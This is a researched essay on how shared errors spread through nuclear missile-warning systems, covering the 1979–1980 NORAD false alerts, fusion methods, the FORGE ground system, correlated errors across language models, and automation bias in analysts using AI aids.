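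Covariance intersection overstates the variance least when the correlation is high, which is also when double counting is worst. With a correlation of 0.8, it gives a variance of 1 when the true figure is 0.9. With no correlation, it still gives 1, but the true figure is 0.5. In attack warning, overstating the variance would widen the range of possible landing points, so officers would have to wait for more data before they could tell which targets are in danger. Fewer false alarms from overconfident tracks might therefore come with more late warnings.

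Reinhardt, Noack and colleagues proved in *Minimum Covariance Bounds for the Fusion under Unknown Correlations* that no method gives a tighter guaranteed bound than covariance intersection for two estimates whose correlation is completely unknown. The proof does not extend to three or more estimates, which matters for a system with four command posts. Engineers who know something about the correlation can use less cautious variants. One variant divides each estimate into a possibly correlated part and an independent part. Even so, *Revisiting Split Covariance Intersection* (2025) describes the bound that this variant uses in place of the unknown true variance as "overpessimistic but computable".

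All these methods require each input to have a realistic variance. They correct for overconfidence about real measurements, but they can't remove a reported missile that no sensor detected. The US false alerts of 1979 and 1980 involved false reports of this kind.

### Two paths to each command post

*Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, by US senators Hart and Goldwater (1980), describes how warning data moved at the time. Four posts assessed the data: NORAD; the Strategic Air Command (SAC) in Nebraska, which controlled the bombers; the National Military Command Center (NMCC) in the Pentagon; and the Alternate National Military Command Center (ANMCC) at Fort Ritchie, Maryland.

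The infrared satellites and PAVE PAWS, a radar that watched for submarine-launched missiles, sent their data directly to all four posts. NORAD also processed these data and sent its results to the other three, so officers there could compare two separate computations of a submarine-launched attack. Every other sensor, including the radars that would be first to track Soviet intercontinental missiles, reported only to NORAD. The other posts could therefore receive radar confirmation of a satellite's detection of those missiles only through NORAD's computers.

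When the data looked threatening or ambiguous, the posts conferred. A missile display conference involved the duty officers. A threat assessment conference added more senior people, such as the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. A missile attack conference would bring in the president, but nobody had ever convened one.

False indications were routine. In 1979, officers held 78 missile display conferences on detections that might have threatened North America and another 1,544 on other events. Most of these conferences followed either a real physical signal that resembled a launch or a change to the sensors. NORAD officials thought computers or communications equipment also produced false information two or three times a year, but they kept no records of this before June 1980.

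### November 1979: the same plausible attack at every post

On 9 November 1979, a simulated Soviet missile attack appeared on NORAD's live warning display and on screens at the other posts. According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), the simulation was part of a software test on NORAD's computers and crossed into the live display for reasons nobody could explain. Newspapers had reported that someone loaded the wrong tape. NORAD's commander later acknowledged that his staff could not reproduce the failure. According to the U.S. Space Force's *721st msg*, the plan had been to use an off-line backup system, so the people running the test presumably thought it was isolated.

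The simulation looked like a real attack because it was designed to. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* describes the pattern as an all-out strike on command centers, bombers and land-based missiles. All four posts saw it, so it did not look like a local glitch. An officer who phoned another post to check would have heard that it had the same picture.

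Defense Secretary Harold Brown sent President Carter an explanation of the false alarm, and a White House military aide, Odom (1979, *NORAD False Alarm*), forwarded it with a covering memo. Brown confirmed that NORAD's staff could not immediately identify the attack as spurious, but he wrote that redundancy and direct paths from the sensors had let officials at SAC and the NMCC detect anomalies within sixty seconds. NORAD's display showed more than 200 incoming submarine-launched missiles, while the satellites and radars were working normally and detecting none. NORAD's own staff noticed inconsistencies after about a minute.

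Noticing an anomaly did not settle whether the attack was real. Brown wrote that a threat assessment conference judged the attack spurious "in less than six minutes" from the first alarm. The Air Force Historical Foundation gives eight minutes from the first appearance of the test data to NORAD's formal statement of confidence that no attack was under way, so the two figures probably measure different intervals. *Defensive Watch*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, says NORAD took only three minutes to realize and correct the error. The Foundation says the test data went out for three minutes, so the magazine may have confused the two durations. Six to eight minutes is at least a fifth of an intercontinental missile's flight time, and a larger share for a missile from a submarine close to the coast.

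During those minutes, ten fighters took off, and so did the president's airborne command post, without him aboard. Accounts differ on whether nuclear forces also reacted. Brown told Carter that no nuclear-armed aircraft were activated and that nobody ordered a higher alert for nuclear forces, but the Union of Concerned Scientists writes that missile crews went on heightened alert and bomber crews went to their planes. The reported number of missiles also varies. A National Security Archive headline gives 1,400, which could include land-based missiles that Brown's figure left out.

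The National Security Archive also quotes a memoir by Robert Gates, later defense secretary, who heard the story from the national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski. In this account, Odom woke Brzezinski to report 250 missiles, then called again to report 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute from telephoning the president when Odom called a third time to say that other warning systems showed no launches. The story is secondhand and its numbers do not match Brown's. If it is broadly right, the larger second number made the warning seem more convincing without adding independent evidence, and the escalation stopped because the other systems did not confirm the launches.

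### June 1980: random numbers at different posts

The next false alerts, in June 1980, came from a fault in the equipment that assembled NORAD's messages to the other posts. NORAD continuously sent test messages to check its communication lines. These had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros for the number of missiles. An integrated circuit in the equipment began replacing some of the zeros with 2s at random, in different fields of the message and for different posts.

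At about 2:26 a.m. on 3 June, SAC's display showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States, and eighteen seconds later it showed more. SAC called NORAD, which had no sign of a launch. SAC's duty controller ordered bomber crews to go to their aircraft and start the engines. SAC's display cleared, then showed intercontinental missiles. Later, the NMCC's display showed submarine-launched missiles. A military summary from that month, *3/6 June False Indications*, records that the alternate center showed nothing.

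Hart and Goldwater report that all the posts had concluded within minutes that the data were wrong, for three reasons: the sensors had detected no missiles, the numbers from NORAD followed no sequence that a real attack would produce, and the posts were receiving significantly different indications from one another.

Three days later, NORAD ran its computers in the same configuration to find the fault, and the false warnings came back. SAC's crews started their engines again. According to the White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), the posts resolved the matter this time without a threat assessment conference. Investigators blamed the 46-cent chip, but Brown told Carter that NORAD could not make it fail again in tests.

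NORAD's displays could not reveal the error because the chip corrupted messages after NORAD's computers had finished their analysis, and NORAD had no display of its outgoing messages. Its officers could truthfully tell SAC that they saw no attack while their equipment was transmitting warnings of one.

| | November 1979 | June 1980 |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the false data | Simulated attack in NORAD's live system | Faulty chip in outgoing messages |
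| Pattern | Realistic mass attack | Random changes in missile numbers |
| What the posts saw | The same attack at all four | Different numbers at different times |
| Direct sensor data | No launches | No launches |

In 1980 the crews had three reasons to reject the warning, but two of them depended on the fault being random. Suppose a fault has an even chance of changing each of three zeros into a 2, independently for each post. There are eight possible results, and three posts would all show the same one only once in 64 times, so comparing displays is a good test for this kind of fault. In 1979 the same comparison would have made officers more confident in a false warning, because a fault early in the shared processing gives every post the same answer. Of the three checks, only the direct feeds worked in both cases.

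### How far the record supports direct feeds

SAC had a direct feed on 3 June, yet its crews still started their engines. The duty officer had instructions to alert the bomber and tanker force on any indication of attack, so he did not have to compare the two displays first. SAC changed the rule after the June alerts. According to Hart and Goldwater, the duty officer now had to compare the direct data with NORAD's under most conditions. *3/6 June False Indications* gives a somewhat looser version, in which SAC would wait until either NORAD expressed confidence in its system or direct data arrived. Under that version, NORAD could still set off an alert alone if it was confident but mistaken.

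The other repairs mostly addressed faults that had already occurred. The General Accounting Office, which audits government programs for Congress, reported in *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981) that NORAD spent $16 million on a separate test facility so that nobody would need to test software on the live system again. NORAD also added checks on outgoing messages, installed a display of what it was sending, and changed the format of the test messages. SAC's new instruction seems the most useful change against unforeseen faults, provided that they did not also affect the direct feed.

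A direct feed cannot reveal an error in the sensor itself. In October 1979, a radar at Mount Hebo, Oregon, detected a rocket body falling out of orbit and generated a false launch report. Sending that radar's data directly to more posts would only have spread the error. A false warning could also coincide with a real but harmless launch. In March 1980, the Soviet Union launched four submarine missiles in a training exercise, and one of them appeared to threaten the United States. If a simulated attack had entered the system that day, the satellites would also have shown some real launches.

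In peacetime such a coincidence is unlikely. If the 78 potentially threatening detections of 1979 were spread evenly over the year, the chance of one starting in any given ten minutes was about 1 in 670. In a crisis, both sides might launch more test missiles and move more forces, so the chance would be higher just when a mistake would be most dangerous. The political scientist Scott Sagan, as summarized by the National Security Archive, similarly argues that a false alert during a Soviet missile test or a period of severe tension could have led to a much stronger reaction, and that officials blamed single chips and tapes instead of the design of the system.

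Direct feeds can also make officers doubt a real attack. If NORAD reports missiles and the direct display is blank, either could be wrong. Hart and Goldwater noticed "an air of confusion" after the crews had rejected the data on 3 June. They asked whether the posts could have handled a real attack that began with stray false data, a question no public test has answered.

Crews rejected all four false warnings in seven months, counting a smaller version of the chip fault on 28 May, but four warnings are too few to show that crews always would. Even if these had been independent trials, a perfect record would be statistically compatible with a failure rate of up to about 50%. They were not independent, because by 6 June everyone knew about the false warning on 3 June. Official judgments of the danger also differed. Hart and Goldwater denied that the United States had come close to unleashing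 nuclear war, while GAO wrote in 1981 that the false messages had nearly caused an international crisis.

The incidents show more reliably how the errors traveled, and no laboratory study gives such direct evidence about warning crews. The satellite feed helped in 1979 because it reached SAC and the NMCC without passing through the faulty computer, and that reason applies to any shared system.

### The case for a common picture

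Six years later, another GAO report, *Attack Warning* (1986), treated differences between the posts as a problem. It found that NORAD used one computer system while SAC, the NMCC and the ANMCC used another, the Command Center Processing and Display System, and that the two did not process and display warning data identically. The posts could therefore assess a nuclear attack differently, which GAO thought might cause "momentary confusion" about its size. The details are in a classified report. GAO listed the mismatch among the deficiencies that the military's modernization program was supposed to correct. The program would give all four posts a standard system, with the main processors at Cheyenne Mountain and SAC.

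GAO had good reasons to worry about differences between displays. A president with perhaps ten minutes to choose a response needs to know whether 20 or 200 missiles are coming, and resolving a discrepancy between two computers uses up some of that time. Many differences also contain no useful information. If one program rounds differently or updates a few seconds later, officers may spend minutes investigating a difference that has nothing to do with whether an attack is real. The posts also need a common picture so that one can take over from another.

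Maintaining separate systems is also hard. In 1986, NORAD needed 18 to 24 months to make many software changes. Some of its computers were so old that the manufacturer no longer sold spare parts, so NORAD made its own or took them from retired machines. One modern, thoroughly tested system could well have fewer faults than two neglected ones. The work on software diversity showed that a second system is a good check only if it is reasonably accurate.

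Standardization also has drawbacks. In its 1981 report, GAO blamed many of NORAD's delays on an order to use the military's standard command computers, which were too slow for missile warning. NORAD had to postpone 49 warning requirements because the machines lacked capacity. GAO wanted NORAD to choose its own computers, as long as they could exchange data with everyone else's. This is consistent with its later complaint, since posts can use different equipment and still agree on formats and definitions.

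The posts may be able to combine a common picture with an independent check. All four could use one display for routine work and for discussing the size of an attack. One or two could also run a simple, separately written program on satellite or radar data that had not passed through the fusion system. This program would only have to show whether the sensors were detecting any launches, not estimate how many missiles were coming or where they would land. That kind of check exposed the 1979 warning as false. Officers would then have fewer pointless disagreements over numbers, and a disagreement over whether there was an attack would be worth investigating.

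GAO's unclassified report does not indicate whether the military considered such an arrangement. It also does not indicate that the new system would end direct feeds. The four posts could use the same standard software and still have four separate data paths, but a fault in that software would affect all four posts.

### From CCPDS-R to FORGE

The replacement, known as CCPDS-R, was in operation by 1997. *Command Center Processing and Display System Replacement (CCPDS-R)*, an entry in the Pentagon's National Security Space Road Map with information from November of that year, describes a system at Cheyenne Mountain and an alternate warning center that correlated and fused warning data from satellites and ground sensors. It reported the results to users worldwide and supported warning for the president and for Strategic Command, which had taken over SAC's nuclear role. Having two fusion centers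 protected against the loss of one site, but not against a software fault if both ran the same programs. The entry doesn't mention a second software design.

The US Space Force is replacing the ground system that processes missile-warning satellite data. Sodders reports in *Sense, Make Sense, Win* that the new system, FORGE (Future Operationally Resilient Ground Evolution), already processes data from two generations of infrared satellites and will take in data from large new constellations in lower orbits. Program officials complained that much of the data in older systems sat in separate "stovepipes". FORGE will process all of it centrally. It is due to support the 2nd Space Warning Squadron, which provides missile warning around the clock, by early 2027.

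Central processing should improve warning. Satellites in lower orbits can follow maneuvering hypersonic weapons that earlier satellites lose after the engine burns out, but they produce more data than the older ground system could handle. Analysts may also find useful signals in data that earlier software discarded. These gains would reduce errors by every cell that uses the results, including misses, which are easy to overlook when comparing false alerts.

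The plans also include data from ground radars, so that FORGE could match a satellite detection with a radar track. This would help officers confirm real launches sooner. But the same system would then process both infrared and radar data, and a processing fault could make the two appear to confirm each other even if the sensors were working correctly.

FORGE is modular, which could help. According to Space Systems Command, the Space Force unit that buys the system, one company developed the data-processing applications and another helped to build the framework they run on. The government owns the architecture, and other suppliers can add software, some of which could use machine learning to identify threats. In principle, two suppliers could process the same satellite data separately and the system could flag any differences. Neither account of FORGE mentions plans for such a comparison,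 and two programs on one framework would still share its clock, incoming data and faults.

The 11th Space Warning Squadron and an intelligence squadron have begun using the processing software, but the public accounts do not show how its output will reach the posts that advise the president. They also do not show whether Strategic Command or the Pentagon will receive satellite or radar data that bypasses FORGE, or whether officers there must compare that data with the fused picture before raising an alert.

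## Shared classifiers, and whether different models help

After a fusion system has built a track, a classifier can label it as a missile, an aircraft or debris. Cells that run the same classifier on the same track get the same label, even when it is wrong. An organization might try to avoid these shared errors by buying classifiers from different suppliers. The best public evidence on whether that works comes from language models, and it suggests that different models make many of the same mistakes.

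### One classifier at every desk

Training fixes the numbers inside a classifier, and every copy then does the same arithmetic. If two posts feed in the same heat signature, both copies might return a score of 0.83 for "missile", and both posts will get an alert if the threshold is 0.80. Ten copies given the same signature would provide no more evidence than one. Human analysts are less consistent. A tired officer may misread a signal that a colleague reads correctly, so a group of people has some protection that identical programs lack.

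Slightly different inputs usually produce slightly different scores. A post that receives its data two seconds later might get a score of 0.79 instead of 0.83 and so receive no alert. Its officers could then mistake a difference caused by timing for an independent second opinion.

The greatest danger comes from inputs unlike any of the training examples, because a classifier can assign high confidence to a wrong answer. A new type of missile or an unusual angle of sunlight can cause every copy of the classifier to make the same mistake. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, compare this kind of risk to planting a single crop variety, which leaves every field vulnerable to the same pathogen.

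An adversary who deceives a shared classifier deceives every cell that uses it. Separate classifiers make this harder, but *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on AI systems that write and test software, warns that some deceptions transfer from one trained model to another. Once engineers find a fault, though, a shared classifier is easier to repair, because one correction fixes it for every cell.

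### How a more accurate algorithm can make a group worse off

Organizations usually adopt a shared algorithm because it is more accurate than the people it assists. Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that a group can do worse after all its members adopt such an algorithm, even under normal conditions. In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm ranks the candidates, using either its own human evaluator or an algorithm that gives every user the same ranking. The firms then hire in random order, each taking its highest-ranked candidate still available.

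Suppose three candidates would be worth 100, 50 and 0 to either firm. A human evaluator ranks the best candidate first 57% of the time, and the algorithm does so 60% of the time. With these illustrative numbers, one of Kleinberg and Raghavan's ranking models gives the following results.

| Who uses the algorithm | Firm A's average hire | Firm B's average hire | Both firms miss the best candidate |
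|---|---|---|---|
| Neither firm | 62.1 | 62.1 | 11.6% |
| Firm A only | 63.9 | 61.4 | 10.6% |
| Both firms | 61.9 | 61.9 | 12.6% |

Each firm gains by switching to the algorithm, whatever the other does, but if both switch, both end up slightly worse off than if neither had. If the shared ranking wrongly puts the best candidate last, both firms miss her, whereas a separate ranking gives her a second chance. The firms do best as a group when one uses the algorithm and the other uses its own evaluator.

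The theorem requires two conditions. One is that when two independent, equally accurate rankings disagree about who is best, the top name on either list is still better, on average, than the second name on that list. The firm that chooses second therefore does better, on average, by using a new independent ranking than by taking the next name on a shared list. The other condition is that a firm does better choosing after a less accurate rival, because such a rival takes the best candidate less often. If both conditions hold, then for any level of human accuracy there is a more accurate algorithm that both firms will rationally adopt even though it leaves them jointly worse off.

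The loss from sharing an algorithm is often small, and it disappears if the algorithm is good enough. In the example, both firms would gain from sharing an algorithm that put the best candidate first more than about 61% of the time. Kleinberg and Raghavan give one case in which sharing reduces the total value by about 4%, and another with three firms in which each firm's average falls only from 0.552 to 0.551. They also found ranking models in which sharing makes no difference, and one case in which the second firm does better with the shared ranking than with its own equally accurate ranking. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) derives a limit on the loss in a related hiring market and concludes that monoculture poses no grave risk there.

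The theorem does not apply directly to warning cells, which judge the same event, whereas hiring firms compete for different candidates. But in both settings, sharing a tool removes a second look, as it did for the two aided cells in the earlier example. A slightly worse average may not matter much to a hiring firm, but a warning organization has more reason to worry about the rare case in which every cell is wrong.

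### Do different models make different mistakes?

In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked three models from different companies (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) to estimate the probability of 568 events whose outcomes were already known. The questions came from Metaculus, an online forecasting platform. A model's error was its forecast minus the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not). The correlation between two models' errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82 and averaged 0.77. The models might have learned some outcomes in training, but the mean correlation was still 0.78 after Spiro removed the 154 questions where this seemed most likely. By the effective-number formula, three models with a correlation of 0.77 count as about 1.2 independent models.

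The 0.77 correlation probably overstates how far the models share flaws. Two forecasters who answered 50% to every question would have perfectly correlated errors, even if nobody could have predicted the events any better. Spiro contrasts the 0.77 with typical correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters, but that range comes from earlier research, not from people answering the same questions as the models. The three models are also several generations old.

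*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. This rate was only about 2 percentage points higher for models from the same company. Accuracy mattered more, as pairs of accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often even when different companies had made them. An organization that buys the best model from each of several suppliers may therefore be buying models that tend to make the same mistakes. One Google model and one from a company called Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although the companies had announced no connection.

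Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge 1,000 pairs of sentences, deciding whether one sentence follows from the other, contradicts it or does neither. The correct answer was the majority view of 100 people. The models' errors had a mean correlation of 0.39, so the nine counted as only 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 pairs, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. About half of these joint mistakes came from a shared tendency to find contradictions where people did not. When all nine agreed, they were right 91% of the time, compared with the 99.99% expected from independent votes. The panel's majority vote was right on 72.0% of pairs, and the best single model on 71.8%. Human annotators counted as 5.8 independent judges, though the comparison favors them because people also set the correct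 answers.

Newer models still fail on the same problems. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) tested 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. All 67 failed on the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2%. Chen's estimate from the correlations between pairs of models was 2.3%. Pairwise correlations cannot determine how often three or more models will fail at once, because every model may fail on a few problems. In Chen's data, there was no underestimate for two models, but it grew as more models were added, so it would probably be modest for three or four warning posts.

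The form of the question also mattered. When Chen tested models on 130 multiple-choice science questions, there were none that every model tested got wrong, but when Chen removed the answer options from 79 such questions, there were 10. Asking whether a missile has been launched is more like multiple choice, since even a guess has a fair chance of being right. But that helps little if the signal itself points every model toward the wrong answer.

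Chen's results also show that diversity helps when the models are similarly accurate. Separate answers from one model had an error correlation of 0.80, compared with 0.42 for different models of similar accuracy. A panel of three different models was on average 2.7 percentage points more accurate than three answers from the best one. But when Chen combined models without matching their quality, the majority vote was on average 10 points less accurate than the best member on a hard set of questions, because two weaker models could outvote a strong one.

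It may be possible to identify models that fail differently before buying them. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, compared 38 models by compressing their written answers. If two texts share patterns, compressing them together saves more space than compressing them separately. The researchers measured how often pairs of models gave the same wrong answer on ten unrelated benchmarks, corrected so that 0 is the level expected by chance. This measure was 0.167 for the pairs with the most similar writing patterns and 0.086 for the least similar, so choosing dissimilar models roughly halved the excess agreement but did not eliminate it. Similarity in the meaning of the answers, which a buyer might notice more easily, made almost no difference.

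More encouragingly, *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) reports a correlation of only 0.12 between Claude and Gemini across 62 tasks, while the other models had a mean correlation of 0.90 with one another. The study measured how far responses drifted, not whether they were correct. With so few tasks, the true correlation between Claude and Gemini could be as high as about 0.36, which is still far below 0.90. Some pairs may therefore be much more independent than others, and a buyer cannot assume that an average applies to a particular pair.

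None of these studies tested missile-warning classifiers. These could be more alike than language models because their developers have so few real launches to train on, or less alike if one uses infrared brightness and another uses radar tracks. Giving classifiers different data therefore seems more promising than giving the same data to two suppliers.

### Do the models' errors reach people?

Correlated model errors matter to a commander only if analysts adopt them. Spiro looked for signs of this in 179 Metaculus questions that were open when OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. For each question, Spiro compared the community's last forecast before November 2022 with its first after the start of February 2023 to test whether the community had moved toward the language models' forecast. On average it had, but it had also moved toward the eventual outcome. After adjusting for that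 outcome, Spiro estimated that the community had moved about 2.3% of the way toward the models' forecast (β = 0.023, p = 0.36).

The 95% confidence interval runs from −0.027 to 0.073, so the data are compatible with no effect or with a move 7% of the way toward the models, but hard to reconcile with a large effect, such as a move of 25%. The lack of a significant result is weak evidence that there was no effect, because a study of this size had only about a 23% chance of detecting a true effect of 0.023.

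Metaculus was also an unlikely place to find a large effect. Its community was much more accurate than the models, and nobody had to consult a chatbot. The platform reports a median forecast, which barely moves if a few people copy a machine. The models that Spiro used did not exist in February 2023, so the study tested for movement toward the answers of later models. Metaculus forecasters were also in a very different position from an officer who has a machine assessment on the screen and a few minutes to act.

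Spiro also found that, before ChatGPT, human forecasters and the models tended to overestimate the same categories of events (r = 0.87). The correlation covers only five categories and could be due to chance. But if models learn errors from human writing, a person who never sees a model's answer may still make the same mistake, so hiding the answer from some reviewers would help less.

In *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) asked 348 participants to predict a person's income, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether someone would want a second date. Each participant answered, saw advice from one, three or five AI advisers, and answered again. Each adviser was a simple program with 70% accuracy. Three advisers produced more accurate final answers than one on the income and dating tasks, but five were not significantly better than one on any task.

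Unanimous advice was very persuasive, even when it was wrong. On the income task, participants whose first answer was correct kept it 60% of the time when two of three advisers opposed it, but 21% when all three did. The figures were 75% and 42% on the reoffending task, and 65% and 32% on the dating task. With five advisers, a single dissenter significantly reduced switching to the majority's answer on two of the three tasks. Participants also became more confident after unanimous advice.

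This makes correlated models more dangerous. Sasahara and colleagues point out that a user cannot tell a unanimously wrong panel from a unanimously right one. Models that share errors are more often unanimously wrong, and people are most likely to abandon a correct answer when the panel is unanimous. Tsuchiya and Baba's participants were online workers on unfamiliar tasks, so trained officers might resist more, although they also have less time.

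### Letting people choose their aids

An organization could offer several decision aids and let each analyst choose. Atwell and Twyman (2023), in *Metawisdom of the Crowd*, compared this with assigning the same aids at random. In one experiment, 947 people predicted the next official US inflation rate. They could use a Federal Reserve statement, a chart from a predictive model, or a chart of price trends for food, energy and other goods. In the other, 1,198 people, plus a control group of 100, estimated the number of candies in a bowl, with measurements or pictures as aids. The table shows each group's average estimate and the square of its error.

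| Group | Inflation estimate (true value 6.8%) | Squared error | Candy estimate (true value 488) | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No aid | 5.1% | 2.75 | 313 | 30,685 |
| One aid, assigned at random | 8.7% | 3.47 | 430 | 3,422 |
| One aid, chosen freely | 8.0% | 1.38 | 527 | 1,508 |
| One or more aids, chosen freely | 7.8% | 1.01 | 536 | 2,293 |
| Only people assigned the most accurate aid | 6.6% | 0.04 | 471 | 283 |

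Letting people choose an aid worked better than assigning one at random in both experiments, although people did not always choose the best aid. Only 51 of the 290 people who could choose an inflation aid picked the Federal Reserve statement, which produced the best estimates. Most chose the predictive model, and they made better use of it than people assigned it at random. In the candy game, the gain came largely from avoiding the worst aid. Atwell and Twyman conclude that the aids themselves also improved group estimates. The candy results support this, but on inflation the group with no aid did better than the group with randomly assigned aids.

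Giving everyone the most accurate aid would have worked far better than letting people choose, but an organization may not know in advance which aid that is. Using several aids protected against choosing a bad one. Giving everyone the same inflation aid, picked at random, would have produced an expected squared error of about 7.2, twice the error from spreading the three aids around. For the candies, it would have been about 11,100, more than three times the error from spreading them around.

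It is unclear how far this carries over to a warning center. Averaging hundreds of numerical estimates lets high and low errors cancel, but errors can cancel much less when three or four cells each report "attack" or "no attack". The aids were texts, charts and pictures, not AI systems. Officers with similar training might also all choose the same tool, which would bring back the shared error.

### What the US military is buying

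The Defense Innovation Unit's planned fusion tool, the Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine, would also help identify threats. According to *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (Peck, 2026), the unit considers existing tools poor at distinguishing objects that are close together and at keeping their models of threats up to date. It wants software that can find patterns "far beyond the capabilities of human analysis alone". Such software could detect threats that people would miss, but officers would find it hard to check a warning based on a pattern they cannot see.

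The tool's alerts could go to an analyst who makes the decision, to a person who supervises the software, or directly to automated command-and-control systems. The unit is aiming for open-source software, which would make it easier for outside experts to look for faults, but also for many organizations to adopt the same code and its undiscovered faults.

Missile-defense contractors are forming partnerships with AI companies. Peck reports that Northrop Grumman announced one with Camgian in July 2026, and that BAE has partnered with Scale AI. Aviation Week's *Golden Dome Czar Sees AI Role To Speed Up Decision-Making* reports that senior military leaders see a key role for AI in command and control for Golden Dome, the planned US missile-defense system. Several suppliers could reduce joint errors if different posts used different suppliers' products. This would help much less if every post received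 one combined assessment, or if the products relied on the same underlying model. Peck does not name the commands that would use the new tool or say whether several would share it.

The Defense Innovation Unit wants bidders to show that their products are significantly faster and more accurate than existing systems. These requirements are sensible, but results from Kim and colleagues suggest that selecting for accuracy alone can favor models that make the same mistakes. The unit could also ask bidders how their software performs on the cases existing classifiers get wrong. A slightly less accurate product that gets many of those cases right could be the better second classifier.

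## How a machine's assessment anchors an analyst

Two cells that see the same wrong label make a joint error only if it misleads both. In the earlier algebra, the chance of a joint error depended on a, the chance that an analyst errs when the tool is wrong, and b, the chance that an analyst errs when the tool is right. Experiments on people working alone give rough values for both. In the studies below, a ranges from about a third to about four fifths and is well above b wherever researchers measured both.

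### How a verdict on the screen changes a judgment

A machine assessment changes where people look. In 2025, researchers at Radboud University tracked radiologists' eyes as they read mammograms (X-rays of the breast) with AI software that marks suspicious areas. The readers spent more time on the marked areas and less on the rest of the breast, according to AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo*. They also became more accurate, according to RSNA (2025), the society that published the study. Focusing on the marked areas works well if the marks are in the right places, but it leaves less attention for anything the software missed.

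A verdict also gives the analyst a starting value. Anchoring happens when a value or verdict seen first pulls a later judgment toward it. In a 1974 demonstration, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman had people watch a wheel of fortune stop at 10 or 65 and then estimate the percentage of United Nations members that were African countries. The median estimate was 25% among people who saw 10 and 45% among those who saw 65, although the number was irrelevant to the question. A classifier's score is probably harder to set aside, because it is a much more reasonable starting point than a number from a wheel.

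Psychologists often describe the result as a weighted average:

final judgment = w × (machine's value) + (1 − w) × (analyst's own reading)

Suppose that the machine's errors and the analyst's own are equally large on average, and unrelated. If two analysts with separate readings both give the machine a weight of w, the correlation between their final errors is

w² / (w² + (1 − w)²)

Each analyst is most accurate with a weight of w = 0.5 on the tool's assessment, which gives a correlation of 0.5 between analysts' errors. Even unbiased analysts who use a shared tool sensibly will therefore make correlated errors. If anchoring pushes w to 0.8, the correlation rises to 0.94.

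Analysts sometimes stop looking for evidence once they have read the machine's assessment. An officer who would otherwise have compared three displays may read only the summary line. This is a clear example of automation bias, and it can happen even when the other displays are in view and easy to read.

A machine's verdict can shift the burden of proof onto anyone who disagrees. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) gives the example of the British Post Office, where faulty accounting software led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 people who ran local branches. Those who relied on the software found it easier to believe in hundreds of thefts than in a software error. An officer in a warning center may be able to accept an alert without explaining why, but has to find a reason within minutes to reject it.

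Agreement with a tool doesn't prove any of these effects, because an analyst might have reached the same answer without it. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) therefore counts over-reliance only when a person switches from a correct answer to a wrong one after receiving wrong advice. Keeping a wrong answer despite correct advice is the opposite error. Researchers can measure both only if they record each person's answer before showing the advice. Otherwise, they have to compare people who have the tool with people who don't.

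### Students with an unreliable aid

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick made that second comparison in the founding experiment on automation bias, published in 1999. *Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes it in detail. Eighty students performed a simulated flight task. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while watching four gauges and a map. They had to press a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point. Half had an automated aid that announced these events and told them what to do.

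The experimenters told the aided students that the gauges and map were always accurate but the aid was not. Of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on another six. The aided students missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, or 41%, while students without an aid missed 0.18 of the same six, or 3%. The aided students also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, or 65%, although checking the relevant gauge or the map would have shown that each was wrong. Nearly a quarter of the aided students followed all six.

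On the other 88 events, where the aid was right, students with the aid responded correctly to 83 and students without it to 72. The aided group therefore gained about eleven correct responses on these events and lost about six on the twelve where the aid was wrong, for an overall score of 88.7 out of 100 compared with 83.7. An organization that looked only at average accuracy would keep the aid, even though the people using it would mostly fail on the same twelve events.

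The students estimated that the aid was right about 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%, so belief in its accuracy does not fully explain their errors. Students who said the aid let them off-load responsibility for the gauges and map made more commission errors, with a correlation of 0.66.

The students had only a few minutes of practice, and their mistakes had no real consequences. The joystick task also kept them busy, which gave them a reason to rely on the aid to monitor the gauges. But checking was far easier for them than it would be for a warning officer, who has no display that is guaranteed to be right.

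### Radiologists given wrong suggestions

Experts follow wrong suggestions too. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which 27 radiologists classified 50 mammograms on a standard scale of how suspicious they looked. The radiologists believed that an AI system was suggesting a category for each image, but the researchers had made up the suggestions. The first 10 were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

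| Experience of the readers | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The least experienced readers judged about 80% of mammograms correctly when the system's suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. Even the most experienced readers were wrong more often than right when the suggestion was wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, cautions that these figures do not carry over directly to practice, because the system was simulated. Its 30% error rate was also high. The right and wrong suggestions were for different mammograms, so some of the gap in accuracy could be due to harder images.

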